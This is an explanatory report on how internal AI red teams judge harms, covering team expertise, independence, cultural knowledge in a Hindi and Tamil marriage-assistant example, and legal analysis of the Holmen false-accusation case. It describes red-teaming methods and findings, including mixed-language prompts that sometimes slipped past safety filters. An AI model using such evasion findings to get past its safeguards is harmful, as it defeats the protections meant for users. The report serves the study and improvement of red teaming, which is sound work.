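# Expertise and independence of internal red teams that evaluate AI harms

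## What internal red teams do and why their makeup matters

A red team is a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can find and fix the faults. Companies that build generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) run red teams against their own products. An internal red team is made up of the company's employees, while an external one is made up of people who are not employees, even if the company selects and pays them.

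Some of an internal red team's work is technical. The rest is harm evaluation, which means deciding whether an output or behaviour would harm someone, whom, and how badly. Outsiders seldom see how employees decide this, partly because non-disclosure agreements often keep red teaming out of view, as Zhang, Milton and colleagues point out in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024). Anyone who relies on these decisions therefore depends on what the team's members know and how free they are to report it.

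### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits military simulations of that era with popularising the term in the United States.

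Military and intelligence red teams challenged their own side's thinking as well as playing the enemy. After the intelligence failures of the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against whatever view prevailed, and the US Army later ran a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to attack the assumptions in their own side's plans. Computer security kept the simulated attacks but, in the view of Majumdar and colleagues, lost much of the self-criticism. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators pose as attackers against classified systems. Success in that kind of test is fairly easy to recognise, since the tester either gets into the system or doesn't.

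AI companies adopted red teaming from the security field. Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team's account of its own work, describes how it first focused on ordinary security flaws and on inputs that fool a machine-learning model. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023, the team increasingly looked for hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, child abuse content and stereotyping, as well as data theft.

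Testing for harmful outputs differs from testing for security flaws, which a tester can usually reproduce, explain and rate by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft write that a tester who finds a harmful output may not know how often the same prompt will produce it, why it appeared, or which other prompts would produce it, and that people can disagree about whether it is harmful. An ordinary user can also trigger such an output by accident, which they consider probably worse than a deliberate attack that yields the same content.

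At a public event at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models on 21 set challenges, which included both kinds of task. One challenge was to extract a hidden credit card number, a result anyone could check, and more than a thousand submissions succeeded. Another was to make a model assert that people of a certain group are less "valuable". The organisers defined that word broadly to include general importance, moral worth and deservingness of human rights, so a judge had to decide whether a given sentence qualified. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from October 2023, concluded that red teaming works well where everyone can agree that the team has found a flaw, and poorly for contested qualities such as fairness. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* still lists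 what it means to "break" a model among the open questions.

### One test, step by step

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, reduces the usual exercise to four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the model. Inside a company, somebody also has to choose the harm to test for beforehand, and somebody has to decide on release afterwards. A good example is one of the Microsoft team's own cases, which examined how a chatbot responds to a user in distress and involved little hacking.

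A red team first chooses which harms to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with possible real-world damage and working back to how it could be caused, considering what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model poses far more risk summarising patient records than helping with fiction. The team will consider distressed users only if someone knows that people talk to chatbots about their grief. It will probably not find a harm that nobody listed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concluded that the instructions implicitly limit which harms can surface. Independence also matters here, perhaps more than at any other stage, because a manager who controls the agenda can keep an awkward subject off it and so prevent any adverse finding about it.

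Next the testers write prompts. In this case they held long conversations while playing someone who had lost a loved one, someone who wanted mental health advice, and someone who expressed an intent to self-harm. Doing that well takes some familiarity with how people in those states write, which may be nothing like a blunt request for something forbidden. It also takes time, and *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of a tool for testing models through invented personas, observes that red teaming competes for time with product release cycles.

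Someone then has to judge the replies and decide, for example, whether an answer to a bereaved person is acceptable or risky. The Microsoft team worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and sort the possible harms to the user by severity. Red teams often use a second language model as the judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this works for simple matters such as spotting explicit sexual content but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where they call in specialists. Testers also need to be able to call a reply harmful without repercussions, because a tester who must defend every adverse verdict to the product's manager has a reason to let borderline replies pass.

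Rating severity means judging how bad a harm is and how often it will occur. Teams can sometimes estimate frequency by counting. To test an image generator for gender bias, the same team wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The repetition let the team measure a rate, which a single picture could not provide. Judging how much a lopsided rate matters requires someone who understands what the stereotype does to the people it depicts. Pressure on the team can also be hardest to notice when it affects severity ratings. If a company's launch rules depend on the rating, moving a finding down one level can allow the release without anyone denying that the problem exists.

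The team then reports its findings. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to address them. So the report has to make sense to engineers who may know little about bereavement and reach someone who can insist on a fix. Majumdar and colleagues want companies to track, rank and fix each finding, then check the fix. They call red teaming without these steps performative.

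The decision on release comes last. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a central review that handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026. A further review covers "sensitive uses", which could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It took more than 450 cases in the same period. These reviewers need to understand the law and the risk that remains after the fixes. They also need the standing to reject a product that colleagues have spent months building.

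### Who does the work

The dedicated red team does less of this work than one might expect. Microsoft's carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Earlier, it had carried out just over 80 operations covering a little more than 100 products. At that ratio, a year's work would cover perhaps 125 products, compared with those 2,500 cases. The periods don't match exactly and many of the cases will be small features, but most releases cannot have had an operation of their own. For those, staff in the product groups largely make the judgement about harm, using central guidance and standard measurements. The Office of Responsible AI, which runs the company's AI policy, defines the categories of harmful content together with the red team.

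Other companies divide the work differently. *PersonaTeaming* describes industry red teaming as increasingly involving policy analysts, domain experts and product managers as well as AI researchers. Domain experts here are people with training or long experience in the field where the harm occurs, such as child protection or discrimination law. Trust and safety staff, who write and enforce rules on abusive or dangerous use of a product, are also obvious candidates for a red team. So are legal and compliance staff, who advise on the law and check whether the company follows it and its own policies.

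A red team's makeup affects what it finds. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, imagine three teams testing a healthcare chatbot: one of engineers from a competitor, one of researchers from an academic lab, and one of advocates for underserved patients. They expect the advocates to explore different concerns from the other two teams. Nobody has run this thought experiment as a real test, but the prediction seems very likely to be right.

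### The claim that employees lack the training

In an essay on red teaming as a social as well as a technical system, Tarleton Gillespie, Ryland Shaw, Mary Gray and Jina Suh suggest that employees who red-team may have little training in the linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters on which the work depends. They also suggest that companies do not reward employees for acquiring this training, and that a company's in-house experts may face conflicting incentives.

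This is an essay, and its authors did not survey red teams or test anyone's judgement. They call for empirical research because little is known about who does this work and how. All four work for Microsoft, so they have a closer view than most academics, but they are also employees commenting on their own industry. Majumdar and colleagues later stated the claim more strongly, writing that "most employee red teamers" have limited proficiency in these fields. The essay's "may" does not support a claim about most red teamers.

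The closest available evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts for language models. All 22 had a computer science background, and none had worked with experts from outside computing on red teaming, although several said such help would be useful. But fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study mostly describes academic research. It applies to companies indirectly, to the extent that they adopt these prompt collections and the definitions of harm built into them.

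Microsoft says that it added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist when it brought security and social harms under one red team, and that the team is separate from the people who build the technology. In April 2025 the team's head wrote in SC Media, a security trade publication, that its members were fluent in 17 languages and included experts in social psychology. These are the company's statements about itself, and they don't show which member judged which output, but they do show that not every in-house team consists only of security engineers. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* stated that many of the most serious failures require domain, language or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate, and announced a programme to bring in outside specialists.

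The essay's warning is plausible, but it is unproven as a description of actual teams because none of these works surveys the qualifications of in-house red-teamers across companies. Finding out whether a particular team has the relevant knowledge requires asking about that team.

### Missing a harm, or finding it and going unheeded

Gillespie and colleagues raise two separate problems. The first concerns expertise, the knowledge and practised judgement a person needs to recognise a harm and gauge it. Much of this is sociocultural expertise, meaning knowledge of the languages, histories and social relations that make an output harmful to particular people. The second concerns independence, the freedom to choose what to test, reach a verdict and report it without the tested company controlling the result. A conflict of interest threatens independence. It exists whenever an evaluator stands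 to gain or lose from the verdict, even if the evaluator behaves impeccably.

A red team that lacks expertise can fail to recognise a harm. Suppose a chatbot answers a grieving user warmly and at length, and encourages the user to keep talking to it and to nobody else. A tester with no clinical knowledge might score the reply as kind. If the team lacks independence, a psychologist on it could flag the reply and explain the danger, and the company could still ship the product unchanged. Friedler and colleagues wrote that finding vulnerabilities is of no use without a plan, resources and people with the power to act. Nobody outside the companies can say how common this second failure is; Gillespie and colleagues note that it is unclear how many of the problems red teams identify ever get fixed.

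The two failures look identical to the user but need different remedies. Hiring a psychologist won't help a team whose reports go unread, and giving a team a direct line to the board won't help if it scored the reply as kind. The team's records can often show which failure occurred, because they include harms that were flagged and left unfixed but not harms that nobody noticed. However, if a tester noticed the harm but wrote nothing down because they expected to lose the argument, the records look the same as if nobody had noticed.

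## Identifying the cultural and linguistic knowledge a test needs

A team's records won't show a harm that none of its members noticed, so the team has to work out what knowledge a test needs before testing starts. Gaps in that knowledge are hard to guess from outside the culture. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops where students in Nigeria tried out image generators. A prompt in Nigerian Pidgin produced a picture of a cat's eye, and some of the students flagged it as harmful because people there associate cats with witchcraft. A tester in California would probably not have flagged it.

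### From users to missing knowledge

The red team first lists who will use the system and who else it will affect, in which languages and places. It then lists the harms each group faces and the knowledge a tester needs to provoke and recognise each harm. Finally, it marks any of this knowledge that nobody on the team has.

For the first step, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, recommend involving people from outside the developer throughout a project. They point to a process from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, that begins with the groups a system is most likely to harm. This helps because teams tend to think first of users who resemble themselves. Some people at risk will never use the product, such as a daughter whose parents ask a chatbot about suitors. Choosing a country is also not specific enough. For the Indian part of their study,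 Rastogi and colleagues chose one smaller city in the north and one in the south, rather than the big metropolitan centres, to capture differences of region and language.

Published lists of harms are a reasonable start for the second step, but a team that relies on one may overlook harms it leaves out. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, built a safety test for twelve South Asian languages around seven categories of harm, including gender and caste discrimination, religious hate and health misinformation. Dowry, the money and goods that a bride's family gives to the groom's, has no category of its own, so a red team that worked only from those categories might never write a prompt about it.

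The third step separates provoking a harmful response from recognising one because the two tasks can require different people. For example, someone who has negotiated marriages knows how a groom's family phrases a dowry demand, while someone who has worked in a women's shelter knows what can happen when the bride's family can't pay.

In the fourth step, the team should write a person's name next to each item, since "we have a Tamil speaker" is too vague to be useful. If an item has no name, the team has no basis for clearing the product on that harm and should say so in its report to the people who decide on release.

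### A marriage and family assistant in Hindi and Tamil

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that answers questions in Hindi and Tamil about marriage and family in India. Its users would include parents looking for a match, couples hiding a relationship, wives in trouble with their in-laws, and single people whose relatives want them married.

Caste is a hereditary ranking that traditionally governed a family's occupation and whom its members could marry. Dalits, whom others once labelled "untouchable", stand outside and below its four main classes. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima AIunty*, cite a 2012 survey in which about 5% of marriages crossed caste lines. They took real profiles from the matchmaking site Shaadi.com, varied the caste and income, and asked five families of language model to rate matches from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste. Same-caste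 matches scored up to about 30% higher than inter-caste ones. Ratings fell as the distance between the castes grew, and Dalit candidates received a further penalty.

Someone still has to interpret those ratings. A model playing a Brahmin groom might be accurately describing a prejudice, which could help a couple who need to know what they will face. But if an assistant used the same ratings to recommend matches, it would exclude Dalits. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of both caste and how families use matchmaking advice.

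To test questions about religion, the team also has to know current rumours. "Love jihad" is a conspiracy theory that Muslim men court Hindu women to convert them, and a worried parent may use the phrase when asking about a daughter's boyfriend. A reply with tips for ending the relationship implies that the theory is true, even if it contains no hateful words.

India banned dowry in 1961, but the practice persists. Demands can continue after the wedding and lead to violence against the bride. Families often avoid the word "dowry", so a request for help with a message about "gifts", or about what the groom's side expects, may involve a dowry demand.

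Insults can be just as indirect. A sneer about a suitor's "quota" job can insult a Dalit without naming any caste, because India reserves a share of government posts for disadvantaged groups. Chamar, in Hindi-speaking areas, and Paraiyar, in Tamil Nadu, are names of Dalit castes that other people also use as abuse, but a member of either caste may use the name in an ordinary question about a wedding.

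Advice that suits one user and endangers another is probably the hardest harm to spot. Naik and colleagues note that marriages between high and low castes have often met with severe violence, including honour killings, so a woman in such a relationship could be killed if she follows advice that is sound for many couples, such as introducing her partner to her parents. Suggesting a civil marriage also needs care, because the usual procedure for couples of different religions includes a public notice 30 days ahead, which can alert hostile relatives. The tester has to know which facts about the user make the advice dangerous and check whether the assistant asked about them.

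Suppose the red team consists of three American security engineers, a clinical psychologist, and a product manager from Delhi who speaks Hindi and comes from an upper-caste Hindu family. Their table might look like this.

| Harm | Knowledge needed to provoke it | Knowledge needed to recognise it | What this team lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste: the assistant steers users away from Dalit matches | How families ask about caste through surnames or "background" | Local caste rankings and the history of untouchability | Knowledge of caste in Tamil Nadu; anyone who has faced caste exclusion |
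| Religion: it treats an interfaith couple as a threat, or assumes that every user is Hindu | Current rumours; Muslim and Christian marriage customs | Which phrases carry a rumour; what each community actually practises | Anyone who knows Muslim or Christian family life in India |
| Dowry: it words a demand, or tells a bride's family to pay | Euphemisms for dowry in both languages | How demands escalate; signs of abuse; the legal ban | A caseworker who has handled dowry disputes |
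| Coded insults: it repeats or explains away abuse | Current slang, including Hindi and Tamil typed in Latin letters | Who uses a word, to whom, and in what tone | Any Tamil; Hindi as Dalit speakers hear it |
| Unsafe advice: it tells a user at risk to confide in family | How a frightened person hints at danger; who else reads the phone | Local patterns of family violence; which services respond | Someone who has supported couples under threat |
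| Pressure to marry: it treats single women as failures | Everyday requests, such as a plan for the week | How praise of marriage can belittle people outside it | The views of unmarried, divorced and widowed women in both regions |

Neither the product manager nor the psychologist fully meets the requirement in any row, even though the team could list Hindi and psychology as covered on a staffing sheet.

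### What translation and keyword lists miss

Translating prompts from English is the cheapest way to fill a gap in Tamil testing. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had researchers with regional expertise write 500 prompts in English, had native speakers translate them into twelve languages, and ran them on ten models. Only 12.8% of prompts received the same safety verdict in every language. This standard is strict, because one differing language counts as disagreement, and a language model gave the verdicts. Individual cases are still troubling. For example, "Are Brahmins superior to other castes?" counted as unsafe in English and Hindi, but as safe or ambiguous in Telugu, Punjabi and Odia. Passing a test in Hindi is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in Tamil.

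Even a well-translated test set contains only what the English author thought of, so it will miss an insult that depends on a Tamil pun. Professional translators can also struggle to mimic real disinformation, according to *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study of automated red teaming across languages, because doing so takes psychological and social media savvy as well as cultural fluency.

The method in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) is a sensible minimum for a team that has to translate its prompts. The researchers used a language model to translate 199 harmful English prompts into five Indian languages, including Hindi and Tamil. Native speakers then checked a small sample for faithfulness, fluency, cultural relevance and preservation of the harmful intent.

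Real users also mix languages within a sentence. Rastogi and colleagues took mixed-language prompts from the PLACES study, translated the non-English parts, and ran both versions through two automatic safety filters. Of the prompts that the filter ShieldGemma flagged in English, about 39% passed in their mixed form. For Perspective API, which scores toxicity, the figure was about 25%. For example, "A man serving raw pork in a masjid" passed, while the version with "mosque" did not. But nearly as often, the filters flagged the mixed version and passed the English one. This happened with a prompt about a man holding *igiya*, the Hausa word for rope. Mixing languages seems to make these filters erratic more than it reliably gets past them.

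Both filters are trained classifiers, and a keyword list would probably do worse. If it contained the two caste names above, it would block a Dalit family's question and pass the sneer about the quota job. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025), which measured South Asian biases in text from language models, found the highest marital bias scores for married people, often because the text praised them. The models glorified marriage and stigmatised unmarried people, especially women. A list of abusive words would miss the bias expressed as praise.

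A language model fluent in Tamil may still lack the cultural knowledge to do the judging instead. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions from native sources in 11 language groups and found that models with strong multilingual performance can have much weaker cultural knowledge. The models were often highly certain about cultural matters they did not know well.

### What history, fluency and lived experience each add

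Historical knowledge helps a tester see why a bland sentence can be degrading, and an outsider can gain it by reading. For example, some tea stalls in Tamil Nadu kept separate cups for Dalit customers, so a tip to set aside separate cups for certain wedding guests evokes caste segregation, not just hygiene.

Knowledge of local society also helps testers spot details that a model has made up. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examined stories about weddings and other rituals that GPT-4 wrote for four Indian states. The rate of made-up caste names was 4.9% for Tamil Nadu and 18.2% for Odisha. A tester who doesn't know the real castes would miss these errors.

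Fluency lets a tester write as users write and notice what a reply implies, but fluent testers can be hard to hire. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) calls human review the gold standard where cultural and linguistic nuance is essential, but notes that red-teamers for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin are particularly scarce. Fluency also doesn't guarantee that a tester has experienced the harm being tested. A Tamil speaker from a Brahmin family in Chennai, for example, may never have been the target of the insults that a Dalit villager hears every week.

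People with lived experience of a culture know what its members currently say and do, much of which nobody has written down. One participant in Karnataka, in southern India, asked an image generator for Indian children greeting their elders with respect. The picture showed a child shaking hands with an elderly person, but the participant expected the child to touch the elder's feet. Another participant noticed that a request for a bride in an Indian marriage produced only North Indian ceremonies. This second observation belongs in the table for a product that serves Tamil families.

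### How testers' backgrounds change the results

In the PLACES study, the largest recent attempt to red-team with local people, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 524 students through universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states and collected 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful images. They compared these with submissions to an earlier open online challenge, whose 104 contributors came mostly from North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both collections. The students used more languages, and they reported broken taboos and bad omens that did not fit the standard harm categories.

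Contrary to expectation, about 74% of prompts from the online challenge contained a culturally specific term, compared with 58% of the students' prompts. The online prompts focused heavily on art, while the students covered a wider range, including food, ritual and social relations. The study can't isolate the effect of background, because the students had workshops, supervisors and weekly feedback that urged them to draw on their own lives. It supports recruiting local people and training them, a stronger measure than recruitment alone.

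*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 images with their prompts. Among the images involving bias, raters trained in safety policy passed many that the diverse group considered harmful. Of the 450 bias images, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters in simulated five-person panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that everyone else would pass.

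The way the researchers chose images raises the policy raters' apparent failure rate in this comparison. They deliberately favoured images that had split opinion, and among the evenly split ones they preferred those that most policy raters had rated safe and the original submitter had called unsafe. Nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics, so the gap could come from their training or their backgrounds.

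In *STAR*, an earlier study of the same question, Google researchers (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) had 225 people attack a chatbot in 8,360 English conversations. When an attack targeted a demographic group, half the attackers belonged to that group. Membership made no significant difference to whether an attack succeeded, but it did affect how annotators judged the conversations. Annotators from the targeted group marked 45% of the conversations as breaking the rules on hate speech or stereotypes. The figure for outsiders is 30% in the paper's text and 39% in its results table. The higher figure fits better with the separate results for the two rules, in which outsiders marked 41% as breaking each rule.

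The difference was significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Group members more often objected when the chatbot referred to their group indirectly or offered a "positive" stereotype. This suggests that a company with few Dalit testers should prioritize having them judge replies over writing attacks, although nobody has repeated the experiment with caste. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that testers could replace "race" with "caste" in their instructions. That would produce prompts, but Naik and colleagues warn that the analogy with race can obscure how caste works, including its reliance on implicit social cues.

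Trained in-house staff can flag harms that a diverse group of raters lets pass. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, compared the verdicts of Google's own trust and safety experts on 350 chatbot conversations with those of a diverse group of 104 American raters, a count that excludes raters removed for carelessness. The verdicts differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert said unsafe and the majority of the group said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. These figures don't show that the experts caught every harm, because a majority vote can hide the objections of the few raters whom an insult targets. Still, a company that replaced its specialists with a representative panel could end up with a laxer test.

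### Platforms that began with their own staff

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) recall in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that many social media platforms first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content. The prevailing rule was "Feel bad? Take it down". Gut feeling works reasonably well for material that would upset anyone in the office, but platforms that started this way often underestimated the harms faced by women, marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and people with stigmatised sexual and gender identities.

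The essay draws this history from earlier scholarship and doesn't measure how much the first moderators missed. Still, a red team working before release probably has a harder job in one respect, because it has to imagine harmful exchanges and has no user complaints to learn from. The moderators judged what users had posted, and the companies learned about some of the moderators' mistakes from complaints and press coverage.

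### Whether identity counts as expertise

There is good evidence that belonging to a group doesn't make someone an expert on harm to it. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, and recorded their demographic and psychological traits. Those traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% when the researchers also considered combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained about 27%. Race was not a significant predictor on its own, but experience of online toxicity was one of the strongest predictors.

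*Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of image safety ratings, reports a broadly similar result. Women gave higher harm scores than men, but this difference did not depend on whether the images concerned women, so the women were not simply reacting to pictures of their own group.

The studies are compatible, because the prompts in *PluriHarms* covered general risks and few would have depended on the kind of group-specific allusion that separated insiders from outsiders in *STAR*. Identity is a poor guide to how someone will rate harm in general, and a somewhat better one for hate speech aimed at that person's own group. A company needs people with relevant experience, which identity only makes more likely. A Dalit engineer who grew up in London may know less about dowry in rural Tamil Nadu than an upper-caste caseworker who has spent twenty years there. The table should therefore specify people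 who have dealt with the harm, and the team should check their knowledge as it would anyone else's.

Companies may be tempted to look for that experience among the minority employees they already have. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear whether companies rely unfairly on these employees to make up for a lack of diversity in their workforce, and note that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. The work can also be distressing. In the Punjab part of the PLACES study, where the budget included a counsellor, roughly 39% of the students used the service.

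Caste adds a difficulty because an employee's caste may not be known at work. Naik and colleagues cite research showing that caste still shapes relations in Indian and diaspora computing workplaces, despite claims that technical merit has made it irrelevant. Asking "the Dalit on the team" to review the caste prompts could force a disclosure that damages that person's career. It also makes one person speak for about two hundred million others. It is safer to advertise the role by the knowledge it needs, pay for it as skilled work, and let people decline without giving a reason. If nobody volunteers, the role stays open until the company finds someone from outside.

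## Identifying the legal and ethical knowledge a test needs

Some of the knowledge missing from the marriage assistant's table is legal. India's ban on dowry applies to people who give it as well as people who take it, so an assistant that tells a bride's family to pay is advising them to commit a crime. A caseworker who recognises the danger to a bride whose family refuses to pay might miss the legal risk to her parents, and a lawyer might know the statute but not that danger.

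### Breaking a harm into its elements

Lawyers analyse a harm by its elements, the separate facts that someone must prove to win in court. If one element is missing, the claim fails, however unpleasant the output. In *Fit for Deployment?*, Effoduh describes taking part in a 2023 red-teaming exercise as a law professor. Effoduh thought of defamation when the model made false statements about a living person, and of the right to have personal data erased when it revealed what looked like training data. The essay suggests that without legal expertise, the team might have recorded both as "problematic outputs" without analysing them further.

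Testers can also use the elements of a legal claim to decide what to test. Suppose a chatbot writes that women make poor engineers. That is insulting, but a discrimination claim usually requires a characteristic that the law protects, an activity that the law covers, such as hiring, and worse treatment because of the characteristic. Many countries also prohibit seemingly neutral practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough justification. If the same model screens job applications, the tester should repeatedly submit CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rejection rates. A difference in those rates could be stronger evidence of discrimination than the insult, even if every rejection is polite.

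Whether a harm is illegal can depend on where it happens. Seattle explicitly banned caste discrimination in 2023. British equality law doesn't list caste, although an appeal tribunal accepted in 2014 that caste can sometimes count as part of a person's ethnic origins. A hiring tool that marks down Dalit applicants is therefore clearly a legal problem in Seattle and arguably one in Britain, though it does applicants the same harm in both places.

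Under European consumer law, the question is whether false or misleading information would probably lead an average consumer to make a purchase, or a similar decision, that they would not otherwise have made. The tester therefore needs to note what the chatbot was helping to sell and what a customer would do next. It also helps to know who can sue. In Germany, a consumer association sued Aesthetify, which runs a medical practice's website, for an order to stop false statements by the site's chatbot, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case. A tester who looked only for an injured patient would overlook this kind of claim. As of June 2026, the case was not final, and an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice was open.

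Some child safety rules depend on who uses the product. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, separates illegal content from content that is harmful to children. Pornography is in the harmful category, so a tester has to find out whether children are likely to use the product. Sexual images of children are illegal regardless of who the users are.

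Lawyers also know what evidence to keep. For most harms, this is the whole conversation, the date, the model version and its settings, any on-screen warnings, and the number of attempts that produced nothing harmful. A screenshot of the worst reply leaves out most of this. Company lawyers will have views on who may see the records, partly because legal privilege can keep some of them out of court.

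### A false accusation under three laws

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. ChatGPT replied with a story about two brothers, aged seven and ten, dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim. It said Holmen was their father, had murdered them and tried to murder a third son, and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The deaths, crimes and sentence were invented, but Euronews (2025) reported that the number and gender of Holmen's children and the name of his home town were correct.

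In March 2025 noyb, a privacy campaign group based in Austria, complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority. The group said the answer was defamatory and breached data protection rules. Defamation and data protection are separate legal questions, and English and American courts would approach defamation differently.

| Question | European data protection law | English defamation law | US defamation law |
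|---|---|---|---|
| Must another person have read it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who has to prove what about the truth? | The company must show that it takes reasonable steps to keep data accurate | The company must prove the claim substantially true | The person accused usually has to prove it false |
| Does the company's carelessness matter? | Yes, in judging whether its steps were reasonable | Usually not, if the company is the publisher | Yes; a private person must prove at least negligence |
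| How much harm is needed? | None for a complaint | Serious harm to reputation, actual or likely | Varies by state; often some actual injury |
| What can follow? | Orders to correct or erase, fines, sometimes compensation | Damages and an order not to repeat it | Mainly damages |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies in Norway, which is outside the EU. It covers information relating to an identifiable person, which can include invented information. The correct details matter because they tie the story to this particular Holmen and make it easier to believe. The regulation requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, and Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* confirms that noyb's case rests on this accuracy principle. A confirmed breach can lead to a fine of up to 4% of global annual turnover.

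It is hard to decide what counts as a reasonable step for a language model, which may hold no entry about Holmen that an engineer could open and edit. When Noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. A regulator might accept blocking as the best available step. It might equally decide that a company that cannot correct personal data should not generate it. Noyb also argues that a small disclaimer about possible mistakes doesn't excuse a false statement, according to *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

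An English libel claim on the same facts would probably fail at once, because Holmen was the only reader and a company does not defame someone by showing a false statement to that person alone. The claim would be stronger if an employer in Leeds had asked about Holmen, read the same story and withdrawn a job offer. The Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, and the UK Supreme Court held in 2019 that this depends on the statement's actual effect, so a single reader who believes it could be enough. The company could not prove the story true, and trying hard to prevent errors would not normally be a defence.

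The company behind the chatbot could still argue that it was not the publisher. In 2009 the High Court in London held that Google had not published the snippets that its search engine assembled automatically from other people's web pages. A claimant would answer that a chatbot composes new sentences, and this process seems too different for the 2009 ruling to settle the matter. If the company is based abroad, the claimant also has to show that England is clearly the most appropriate place to sue.

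If the employer were in Ohio, the company's conduct would become central. A private person suing there has to show that the company was at least negligent, so a court may want to know what the company tested, what it found and what it did about it. A red team report that described false accusations and led to no fix could help the person suing. Warnings on the screen may help the company. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement in an answer to a journalist. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings and the journalist's own doubts. It also found no proof of fault or damage. Courts in other states need not follow that ruling, but it gives a disclaimer far more weight than noyb thinks European law allows.

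No decision on the Holmen complaint appears to have been published as of December 2026. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since updated its models (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). ChatGPT stopped producing the story, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's new access to web search. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb still worries the false data may remain in the model.

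A red team that repeated Holmen's question today would get a harmless answer and might close the finding. Someone who knows data protection law would keep it open until the engineers had checked whether the accusation returns with search switched off. They would also want the full conversation, because a record of the last question alone would be misleading if earlier prompts contributed. Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* reports that Holmen's question came among a string of other prompts, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that nobody has established how the story arose.

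Testing whether a model produces false claims about private people raises its own data protection problem, because testers must collect accurate information about those people to check the claims. Using the names of volunteers who agree to be tested is a sensible way to avoid this problem.

### When the law restricts the test

Keeping evidence from a test can be a crime. In the UK it is illegal to make, possess, show or distribute sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones. Ofcom concluded in July 2024 that firms could not directly red-team for this content without risking prosecution. Good intentions and an employer's instructions do not remove the risk. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes a similar obstacle for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, and adds that developers therefore cannot verify whether their safeguards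 work. Most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

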